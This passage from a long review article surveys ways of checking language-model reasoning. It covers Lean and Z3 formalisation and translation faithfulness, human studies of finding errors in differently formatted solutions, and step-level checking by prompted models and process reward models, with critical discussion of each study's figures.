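| Best of five, Lean states only | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| Best of five, process reward model only | 58.1 | 79.8 |
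| Best of five, both | 60.0 | 80.4 |

Adding the Lean results to the reward model improved Llama 3.1 by 1.9 points and GPT-4o by 0.6. Checking a step in Lean takes an estimated four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model.

### When the translation is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that Lean and Z3 check the formal statement, not the sentence it was translated from. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a step concludes that the original price was $36. The Lean version has the premise that the sale price is 0.4 times the original, and the proof succeeds. If the translator had misread the discount and written 0.6, the correct answer of $36 would have been unprovable, and Lean would have accepted a proof of $24, the answer a solver would reach by making the same mistake.

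Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare their Lean statements with the original steps. It rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches, though it is a small and now rather old model.

A translator used for checking must also preserve mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translators do this, using 12,784 steps from solutions that human annotators had marked as free of errors. A model made a small change to each step so that its conclusion no longer followed. Eight systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. A translation had introduced an error if it turned a correct step into a refutable statement, and had removed one if it turned a faulty step into a provable statement, which Cornish and colleagues call "silent correction".

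All four models specially trained for formalisation often repaired faulty steps when translating them, even on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to repair faulty ones on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training the models to produce provable theorems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired faulty steps considerably less.

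In one case, a faulty step involved a number x with 3^x = 5. The specialised model Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies the equation. In logic, any conclusion follows from premises that can't all be true, so Lean accepted the false claim.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, studied the translation of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and use Lean's error messages to correct its drafts. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as having the right meaning. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Most of the rise in well-formed translations came from access to Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the translations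 gained this way failed the judges' test of meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it had no tools. A further review attributed only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejections to translation errors. The reviewers were also models, and one was Opus 5.5, which was partly reviewing its own work, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. However, the translated statements came from textbooks and nearly all were true, so the improvement is only weak evidence of whether these models would preserve an error in a faulty step.

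Steps in unusual solutions are also hard to translate. *LeanTutor* (2026), a system that helps students with proofs, is given the teaching staff's solution along with the student's work. It correctly translated only 32% of the student steps whose Lean version did not already appear in the staff's solution.

### Ways to check the translation

One remedy is *back-translation*, in which a model turns the formal statement back into ordinary language for comparison with the original. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a tool for undergraduates who don't know Lean. A student clicks on a sentence of a proof and sees what the system took it to mean. If the tool displayed "five bottles break in each crate", a reader who could see the question would notice the mistake. But *FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can also hide an error. A loose translation such as "five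 bottles are broken" would fit both the correct and incorrect readings.

Another approach is to produce several translations and test whether they are logically equivalent. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with other translations of the same statements, making 183 pairs. Software proved the two translations equivalent in 113 pairs. In the other 70, the search ended without an answer, which doesn't show that the meanings differ. A proof of equivalence is stronger evidence, but two translations can share a misreading, just as a prose solution and a program can both arrive at $108.

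A model can also judge a translation's meaning and send mistakes back for repair. *MathForm* (2026), a system for producing training data, allows up to three attempts per statement and discards statements that never pass. About 69% of the translations it kept passed on the first attempt. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer comparison that matches the prose and its formal translation phrase by phrase, so that a reviewer can see which words lack a counterpart. Its test set contains 4,982 such matches, and finding them automatically was difficult when the meaning depended on context.

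The most direct response is to have a person read the formal statement and leave the proof to Lean. For the bottle step, this means reading three premises and a conclusion. According to *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), review by mathematicians who know Lean is reliable but impractical on a large scale. Even these reviewers sometimes disagree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the translations.

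### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In research mathematics, reading only the statement can save a lot of work. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model in a 249-page manuscript, together with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof assumes. If these proofs assume no extra axioms, a reader who trusts Lean's kernel can check the ten theorem statements and their definitions instead of every argument in the manuscript.

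On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and many, but not all, have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors and promised to correct them quickly, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

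The first corrections came within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version at that point, so mathematicians still had to check the rest by reading the arguments. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs.

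A complete Lean proof shows that the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. This rules out a sign error in the formal argument, but the manuscript could still contain one because its prose may argue differently from the Lean proof.

A reader must still check that the formal theorem, and every definition it uses, matches the claim in the manuscript. This can be hard in a specialised field, where some definitions may be new to Lean. A condition that no object satisfies would make a theorem true but worthless, as the impossible equation did in the Kimina example. The reader must also decide whether the theorem answers the open problem.

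Checking a proof in Lean also can't show who had an idea first. Scientific American reported that experts who studied the ten August results found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

Independent checks of the October results had barely begun by 7 October, and mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that such reviews usually take months or years. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release the results, but the panel had not endorsed them.

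### Reasoning that resists formalisation

Everyday reasoning often leaves assumptions unstated and terms undefined, which mathematicians try to avoid. This helps explain why so few of the tax-law chains passed in Feng and colleagues' tests. One chain failed on the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications" because the formal language they used could not express "might". Some logics can express possibility, but a translator would first have to decide what the writer meant by the word.

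Exceptions are also hard to express in first-order logic, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds another. A shopkeeper may reason that unbroken bottles can go on sale, then change her mind on learning that the drink is past its date. To formalise her rule, a translator would have to list the exceptions in advance or use a logic designed for them. Translating vague words such as "expensive" also requires a cut-off that the speaker probably never chose.

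Liu and colleagues expected geometry and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, to be difficult to handle in Lean. Their results support this only for geometry, where the prover proved 72.3% of the statements. It proved 81.4% in combinatorics, almost the same as in algebra. These rates exclude steps that never became valid Lean statements.

In other cases, the translation works, but the result depends on a premise that may be false. One biomedical chain stated that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), then concluded that large drug molecules could pass through them. Z3 found a contradiction, but only after the model had added, as common sense, the premise that all such drug molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. Checking that premise requires knowledge of pharmacology.

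## How well people find errors by reading

An interpreter can do the arithmetic and Lean can check a proof, but a person often still has to compare the steps with the question. Researchers measure how well people do this by showing them solutions with known errors and recording whether they notice an error and which step they think is wrong.

### The same solution in four layouts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a solution is presented affects how well people find errors in it. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two American universities, all of whom had taken a mathematics course beyond high school. Each student was randomly assigned one of four formats and judged ten solutions to GSM8K problems. Students who marked a solution as incorrect also had to name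 the faulty step.

The solutions had four to seven steps, and the errors came from an existing dataset that labels the location of each error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first turned each solution into an outline with tags for its facts, formulas and calculations. A model then produced all four versions from that outline, so they had the same content.

The plain CoT version was ordinary text. The interactive CoT version showed the text one step at a time, next to the problem and a short summary of its numbers, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. The third version used pseudo-code, an informal notation that resembles a program, with a panel showing the value of each variable as the student stepped through the lines. The fourth was a graph with quantities as boxes and operations as lines between them.

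| Format | Correct verdicts (%) | Faulty step identified (%) | Seconds per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CoT | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive CoT | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

Students did significantly better with each interactive format than with plain CoT, both in their verdicts and in finding the faulty step. The verdicts did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats. Pseudo-code was only 1.9 points ahead of interactive prose on verdicts and 0.8 points ahead on finding the step, so this experiment does not show that people check code better than well-presented prose. Changing only the layout of the prose raised the share of faulty steps found by 13 points.

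Zhou and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. The summary of the problem's numbers is an obvious candidate, because a student could compare it with each step. In ordinary use, though, the model that misread the problem might also write the summary. A summary that listed "broken bottles: 5 per crate" would make the wrong answer of $108 look better supported, unless the reader checked it against the question.

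### What the scores can support

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire the students. But with this imbalance, a format could raise the score just by making students more suspicious.

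The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution. With plain CoT, students caught between 71% of errors (if they all judged that solution correctly) and 82% (if they all misjudged it). With the graph, they caught between 84% and 95%.

Naming the faulty step is a better test because people can't do it by marking everything as incorrect, and a random guess among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The gains of 13 to 19 points on this measure are the strongest evidence that the interactive formats helped.

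However, the paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for differences in verdicts, in naming the step and in time. Three separate measurements are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful because the averages differ by at most seven seconds, the standard deviation within each format is about 40 seconds, and no pair of formats differed significantly. The comparisons of each interactive format with plain CoT have separate test results without this problem, but the differences between interactive CoT and plain CoT were only just significant, with p-values of 0.047 for verdicts and 0.045 for naming the step.

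The nine wrong solutions each contained a different type of error:

- calculation
- counting
- a wrong value from the question
- a contradictory step
- a missing step
- invented information
- unit conversion
- a wrong operator
- a confused formula

In the appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy did not differ significantly between formats for any of these error types, although the interactive formats tended to score higher on most. They conclude that the benefit extends across error types. That is possible, but each student saw only one error of each type, so there were only about 31 judgements per type in each format. A test with so few judgements could easily miss a difference of 10 or 15 points. It also can't show whether, for example, pseudo-code helps more with wrong operations than with misread numbers.

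Students also couldn't run their own tests on the pseudo-code. They stepped through lines and values that the researchers had prepared. Because every format carried the same errors, the pseudo-code could include a calculation error such as 12 × 8 = 98, which a real interpreter would not produce. Readers of a real program of thought don't have to check the arithmetic, so they might find more of the other errors, or they might trust a faulty plan because the program ran. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because it tested how well students read a code-like notation.

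### Plain prose and structured prose

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found an advantage for the plainest kind of reasoning. They compared six prose formats, all written by GPT-5. Their 50 participants came from university courses, and each worked on one kind of task: GSM8K problems, factual questions that required combining several passages, or puzzles involving logic and symbols.

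Besides a direct answer and a plain CoT, the formats included:

- *self-consistency*, with reasoning from several attempts and a score for how well they agreed
- *Plan-and-Solve*, which states a plan and then carries it out
- *Least-to-Most*, which answers a series of smaller questions
- *Buffer of Thoughts*, which applies a general template for that type of problem

Lim and colleagues inserted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. The table shows how often participants found the error and how many later chose each format as the most helpful. The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. The column for the right step includes only cases in which the participant said a particular step was wrong.

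| Format | Errors noticed | Right step named | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain CoT | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
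| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Participants noticed between 92% and 96% of the errors in every format. This may have been easier than checking a single answer from a model, because in the error-finding task each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare them.

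The formats differed more in how well participants could find the faulty step. They identified it in 21 of 22 cases with plain CoT but only 12 of 21 with Plan-and-Solve. If the two formats were equally easy to check, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 comparisons. However, that calculation compares the best of six formats with one of the worst, which makes a large gap more likely. The difference in false alarms, 7.7% against 19.2%, is much weaker evidence because it amounts to only three judgements.

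A plan may make an error harder to locate because the same mistake can appear in both the plan and a later step. If a plan for the bottle problem includes "subtract five bottles from each crate" and a later step calculates 12 × (8 − 5), a reader could reasonably identify either one as the error. But structure doesn't always make errors harder to locate, since participants did nearly as well with Least-to-Most as with plain CoT.

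GPT-5 wrote each format from a different prompt, so the formats also differed in wording, length and amount of detail, not only in structure. Of 140 candidate problems, Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, and these were probably the easier ones. They list program of thought among existing reasoning methods but did not test it, so their results are not direct evidence about code.

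### Preference and performance

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that did not help them most. Plan-and-Solve received the most votes for overall usefulness but had one of the lowest rates for finding the faulty step. However, it won by only 13 votes to 11, and plain CoT came first, with 16 votes, when people chose the format that made errors easiest to detect.

Participants' opinions of Least-to-Most conflicted more clearly with their rate of false alarms. They chose it most often as the format that made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, and as the one that best helped them evaluate a solution critically. But it also had the highest rate of false alarms, again by only a few judgements. Preference and performance agreed better in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where students rated the graph highest for understanding and for finding errors, and also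 performed best with it.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a format designed for people who have to check and correct a model's work. Each step lists its goal, premises and result, so a reader can check it without searching through the rest of the solution. Clicking on a statement highlights the earlier ones it depends on. If a step is wrong, the reader can write a correction, and the model redoes the solution from that point.

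Schröppel compared this format with standard CoT in an online experiment. He recruited 122 people and excluded those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the problems or answers, which left 80. Each person checked four GSM8K solutions by Llama 3.3 70B, two of which contained errors the model had made itself.

| Measure | User-centred format | Standard CoT |
| --- | --- | --- |
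| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct verdicts on first answers | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers that feedback put right | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier to use and more useful, but they scored lower with it on both measures of performance, although neither difference was statistically significant. Neither group did very well, since guessing would give 50% correct verdicts on average.

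The last row of the table covers only people who recognised at least one of the two wrong answers. These were 24 of the 43 people who saw standard CoT and 13 of the 37 who saw the new format. Nearly two thirds of the people who saw the new format therefore missed both errors, even though it was designed for checking and they rated it highly.

Length may be part of the reason. The new format averaged 1,089 tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes), compared with 345 for standard CoT. Some of these were hidden tags, but the visible reasoning was also longer because each step had to repeat its context. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure.

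This could help explain why Zhou and colleagues found a benefit from structure when Schröppel did not. Their interactive formats rearranged the same solution and highlighted parts of it, whereas Schröppel's model wrote much more text. The comparison is only suggestive, because the readers and errors also differed. Zhou and colleagues' students worked in a classroom and mostly saw labelled errors from a dataset, while Schröppel's participants worked online and saw mistakes that Llama 3.3 had made by itself. That model answers about 95% of GSM8K problems correctly, so the problems it gets wrong may be unusually confusing for people too.

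### When readers can't solve the problem themselves

A student can check the bottle problem by multiplying 12 by 8, without relying on the model's explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that most readers could not check without the explanation. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and recruited high-school graduates who knew the basics of these subjects but were unlikely to solve the problems.

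Five groups of 25 people took part. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct verdict. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

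| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct verdicts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Seeing the reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers. They accepted 54.0% of wrong answers when shown the full trace and 54.2% when shown no explanation.

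Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support this very well. People who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers but no more of the wrong ones, and their verdicts were correct more often. Palod and colleagues also report that traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with the answer alone. The results for people who saw an argument for the answer fit the conclusion better, since these people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

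People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted wrong answers least often, 46.9% of the time. This is promising, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so the improvement over seeing the answer alone is about seven judgements. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with these figures.

People also said before each problem whether they could solve it. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0% of verdicts were correct with the answer alone and 63.6% with the full trace. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, 46.7% were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. The groups are small and people rated their own knowledge, but the results suggest that an explanation may distract someone who can already check the answer.

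People judged answers less accurately when they felt they understood the reasoning. When they said a trace had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. A legible explanation may therefore make readers less careful.

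One exam question shows why these problems are much harder to check than GSM8K. It asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the model uses a symmetry rule to reach the correct answer, π²/4 − 2. A reader who doesn't know the rule can follow the algebra but can't tell whether the rule applies. A short program could approximate the integral and get about 0.467, which matches π²/4 − 2. This would confirm the answer even if the reader didn't understand the symmetry argument, though someone would still have to check that the program had the right function and limits.

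Zhou and colleagues' students, who could solve grade-school problems themselves, caught at least 71% of errors even in plain prose, while Palod and colleagues' participants rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers when they saw the full trace. The tasks differ in other ways, including the length of the reasoning and the share of wrong answers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the readers' ability to check. But results from students reading grade-school arithmetic probably overestimate how well people can check reasoning in subjects they don't know.

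### Readers who don't program

People who can't program may receive many lines of code from a language model and have no way of telling whether the code does what they asked for. According to estimates in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), 63% of people who create software by describing it to a language model are not programmers.

Zhou and colleagues' pseudo-code results offer indirect evidence on whether programming experience helps readers find errors. Students found pseudo-code the most engaging format, but only 57% rated its step-by-step presentation neutral or positive, compared with 82% for interactive CoT and 97% for the graph. Zhou and colleagues suggest that students who were not used to code had to work harder to read the notation. They did not report results separately for students who could and couldn't program, so the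 two groups may differ greatly from the average of 82.5% correct verdicts.

Even some knowledge of programming may not be enough to find errors by reading. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginners struggled to understand code written by language models. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several scientists who write code for their research said they read the model's code line by line, while others looked for familiar patterns, such as a loop over the right items. Records of their work still showed cases where they seemed to have missed errors. One researcher accepted a piece of code and noticed nothing unusual about it until the interviewer asked.

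Assertions written by a model also need a competent reader. According to *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), even programmers often misjudge them and are overconfident in their judgments. A reader could easily overlook the difference between `unbroken + 5 == 96` and `unbroken + 12*5 == 96`, although only the first matches the bottle problem.

Some of the scientists had the model explain its code in ordinary language, and one asked it what it had changed instead of comparing two versions of the code. The reader then checks the explanation, which may not match the code. For example, "Remove the broken bottles, then multiply by the price" fairly describes the correct program, but a model might also give that description of the program that removes five bottles from every crate.

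*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined this situation with business users, who judged explanations of code for analysing data. The researchers suggest that people may judge more reliably with something other than prose. They cite earlier work in which visual editors, and spreadsheets that split a calculation into helper columns, made errors easier to diagnose. For the bottle problem, a spreadsheet could have separate columns for the bottles received, broken and left. A shopkeeper who has never seen Python would probably notice a 60 in the column for broken bottles.

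*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* instead proposes giving the user a readable description tied to what the code does, with suspicious passages highlighted. This would reduce the risk that the description and the code disagree, but the user would still have to notice that "five bottles broken in each crate" is not what the question says.

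## How well models find errors by reading

A language model can read the steps instead of a person. It doesn't tire, and it is cheap enough to check every step of thousands of solutions. The two main methods are to prompt a general-purpose model to judge a step and to train a process reward model to score every step.

### One step and its premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, showed ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whole chains of thought and asked whether each was correct. They used six sets of problems, each with 50 chains that human annotators considered valid and 50 that contained mistakes. ChatGPT accepted 97% of the valid chains but rejected only 7% of the faulty ones.

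They suspected that irrelevant information distracted the model, so they designed a format called *Natural Program* to remove it. Despite the name, it contains no code. The model numbers the facts in the question, then writes steps that cite the statements they rely on. The bottle problem might look like this:

```text
#1. The shop receives 12 crates of 8 bottles.
#2. Five bottles break in all.
#3. The shop sells the rest at $3 each.
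#4. How much money does the shop take in?
#5. (by #1) The shop receives 12 × 8 = 96 bottles.
#6. (by #2 #5) 96 − 5 = 91 bottles remain.
#7. (by #3 #4 #6) Final Step: The shop takes in 91 × 3 = $273.
```

The prompt for checking step 6 contains only that step, statements 2 and 5, one worked example, and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". A chain passes only if every step passes.

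| Test | Whole chain: valid accepted (%) | Whole chain: faulty rejected (%) | Step by step: valid accepted (%) | Step by step: faulty rejected (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 98 | 2 | 84 | 84 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 96 | 4 | 72 | 62 |
| MATH | 100 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| AddSub (simple sums) | 92 | 6 | 95 | 40 |
| Dates | 100 | 26 | 90 | 56 |
| Last letters | 96 | 6 | 96 | 6 |
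| Overall | 97 | 7 | 85 | 54 |

Checking step by step caught far more errors, but false alarms rose from 3% to 15%. When Ling and colleagues gave the step-by-step checker all the premises and earlier steps instead of only the relevant ones, it still caught 48% of the faulty chains, but it also rejected 34% of the valid ones. Most of the gain in errors caught therefore seems to come from judging one step at a time, while leaving out irrelevant premises mainly reduced false alarms. On GSM8K, however, leaving them out also raised the share of errors caught from 56% to 84%.

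The method failed on the last-letters task, in which the model joins the final letters of several words. Ling and colleagues suggest it failed because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so the method can leave little out.

The checker also missed a misreading. In one question, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then gets 27 more pennies and another 19, and the question is how many pennies she has. The answer is 63, but ChatGPT converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the checker, which was also ChatGPT, did not flag the error. A misreading in the numbered facts could also go undetected, as it could with Lean, because the checker is given only the listed premises.

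When Ling and colleagues discarded the chains that failed their checks and took a vote among the rest, final answers became slightly less accurate. They attribute this largely to discarded chains that had the right answer but faulty reasoning. In one, the model correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only one of the two premises it needed. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With their default of ten chains per problem and three votes on each step, a problem with three-step solutions requires 90 checks.

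### Scoring every step

A process reward model can score all the steps in a single pass. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 to predict, at the end of each step, the probability that the step was correct. They scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities, which gives an estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Other researchers use the lowest step probability as the score.

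The two rules can disagree. In this invented example, a process reward model scores three solutions to the bottle problem:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| B, correct | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| C, with 12 × 8 = 98 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Both rules rank C last, but the product ranks B first and the minimum ranks A first. The product also gives longer solutions lower scores, since three steps at 0.95 give 0.86 and ten give 0.60. The choice of rule made little difference to Lightman and colleagues' results. When their model picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the chosen answer was correct for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems.

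A script can locate an error by taking the first step whose score falls below a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5, which would pick out step 1 of solution C. The later scores in C are harder to interpret because those steps depend on the incorrect 98. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the whole solution up to each point instead of each step separately, so the solution counts as wrong from the point where the 98 appears.

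### Labels from people and labels from continuations

A process reward model learns from steps labelled by people or automatically. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. To qualify, the labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

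The researchers chose to label solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current process reward model, so that the labels would correct its mistakes. The finished model still missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. The solution counts five ways for Bob to return the same colour, but there are ten, because he has two balls of that colour to choose from. The model accepted this inference error.

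Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps using *continuations* instead. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a script compares the answers with the answer key. A *hard label* marks the step as good if at least one continuation gets the right answer. A *soft label* is the fraction of continuations that do, so two successes in eight give 0.25.

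*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation needed by using a binary search to find the first error. In a solution with 16 steps, the search first samples continuations from step 8. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the search treats the first eight steps as correct and moves to the second half.

Continuations measure whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. After writing 12 × 8 = 98, a model may redo the multiplication, find 96 and finish with $273. The hard label then marks the false equation as good. If the model recovers from this mistake 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight continuations is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The opposite labeling error occurs on hard problems. If a model finishes correctly from a sound step only 10% of the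 time, all eight continuations fail in 43% of cases, and the step is labeled bad.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell when they used more continuations, apparently because a wrong step was then more likely to lead to a right answer by chance. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct such labels by having a model read the continuation. If the continuation fixes a flaw in the step, the model relabels the step as incorrect.

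### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models locate errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Each label needed three experts to agree. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of five experts agreed, so the remaining cases are probably clearer than average.

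A checker's answer counts as right on a faulty solution only if it identifies the exact step with the error, and on a correct solution only if it reports no error. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on faulty solutions (a) and on correct ones (b), 2ab / (a + b). A checker that never reports an error scores 0% on faulty solutions and 100% on correct ones, so its F1 is 0%, while the ordinary average would be 50%.

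Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this test to compare kinds of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on labels from continuations, a larger model acting as judge, and PRM800K. They then trained stronger checkers, called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, using only solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on the error's location. The table shows results for the easiest and hardest sets of problems, and its last column gives the average F1 over all four sets.

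| Checker | GSM8K, faulty (%) | GSM8K, correct (%) | Omni-MATH, faulty (%) | Omni-MATH, correct (%) | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B, continuation labels | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 7B, model-judge labels | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 | 96.4 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |
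| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7 | 97.9 | 64.8 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

Continuation labels worked best of the three on GSM8K but badly on olympiad problems, where the checker found few errors and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. This would make sense if the model writing the continuations often fails on hard problems. The human labels gave the best average, although they covered fewer than a third as many solutions.

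The ranking reversed when the researchers used these checkers to pick the best of eight solutions and measured how often the chosen answer was right. Continuation labels gave the highest accuracy, 65.9%, and human labels the lowest, 64.9%. A simple majority vote did better than all of them, at 66.2%. The differences are small, but they show that a checker's success at choosing right answers is poor evidence that it can judge steps.

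The difference matters most for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues report that experts found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B identified the wrong step in 64.5% of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions that had right answers but contained errors. The 7-billion-parameter model did so in 28.2% of them when trained on human labels and in 1.2% when trained on the continuation labels from *Math-Shepherd*.

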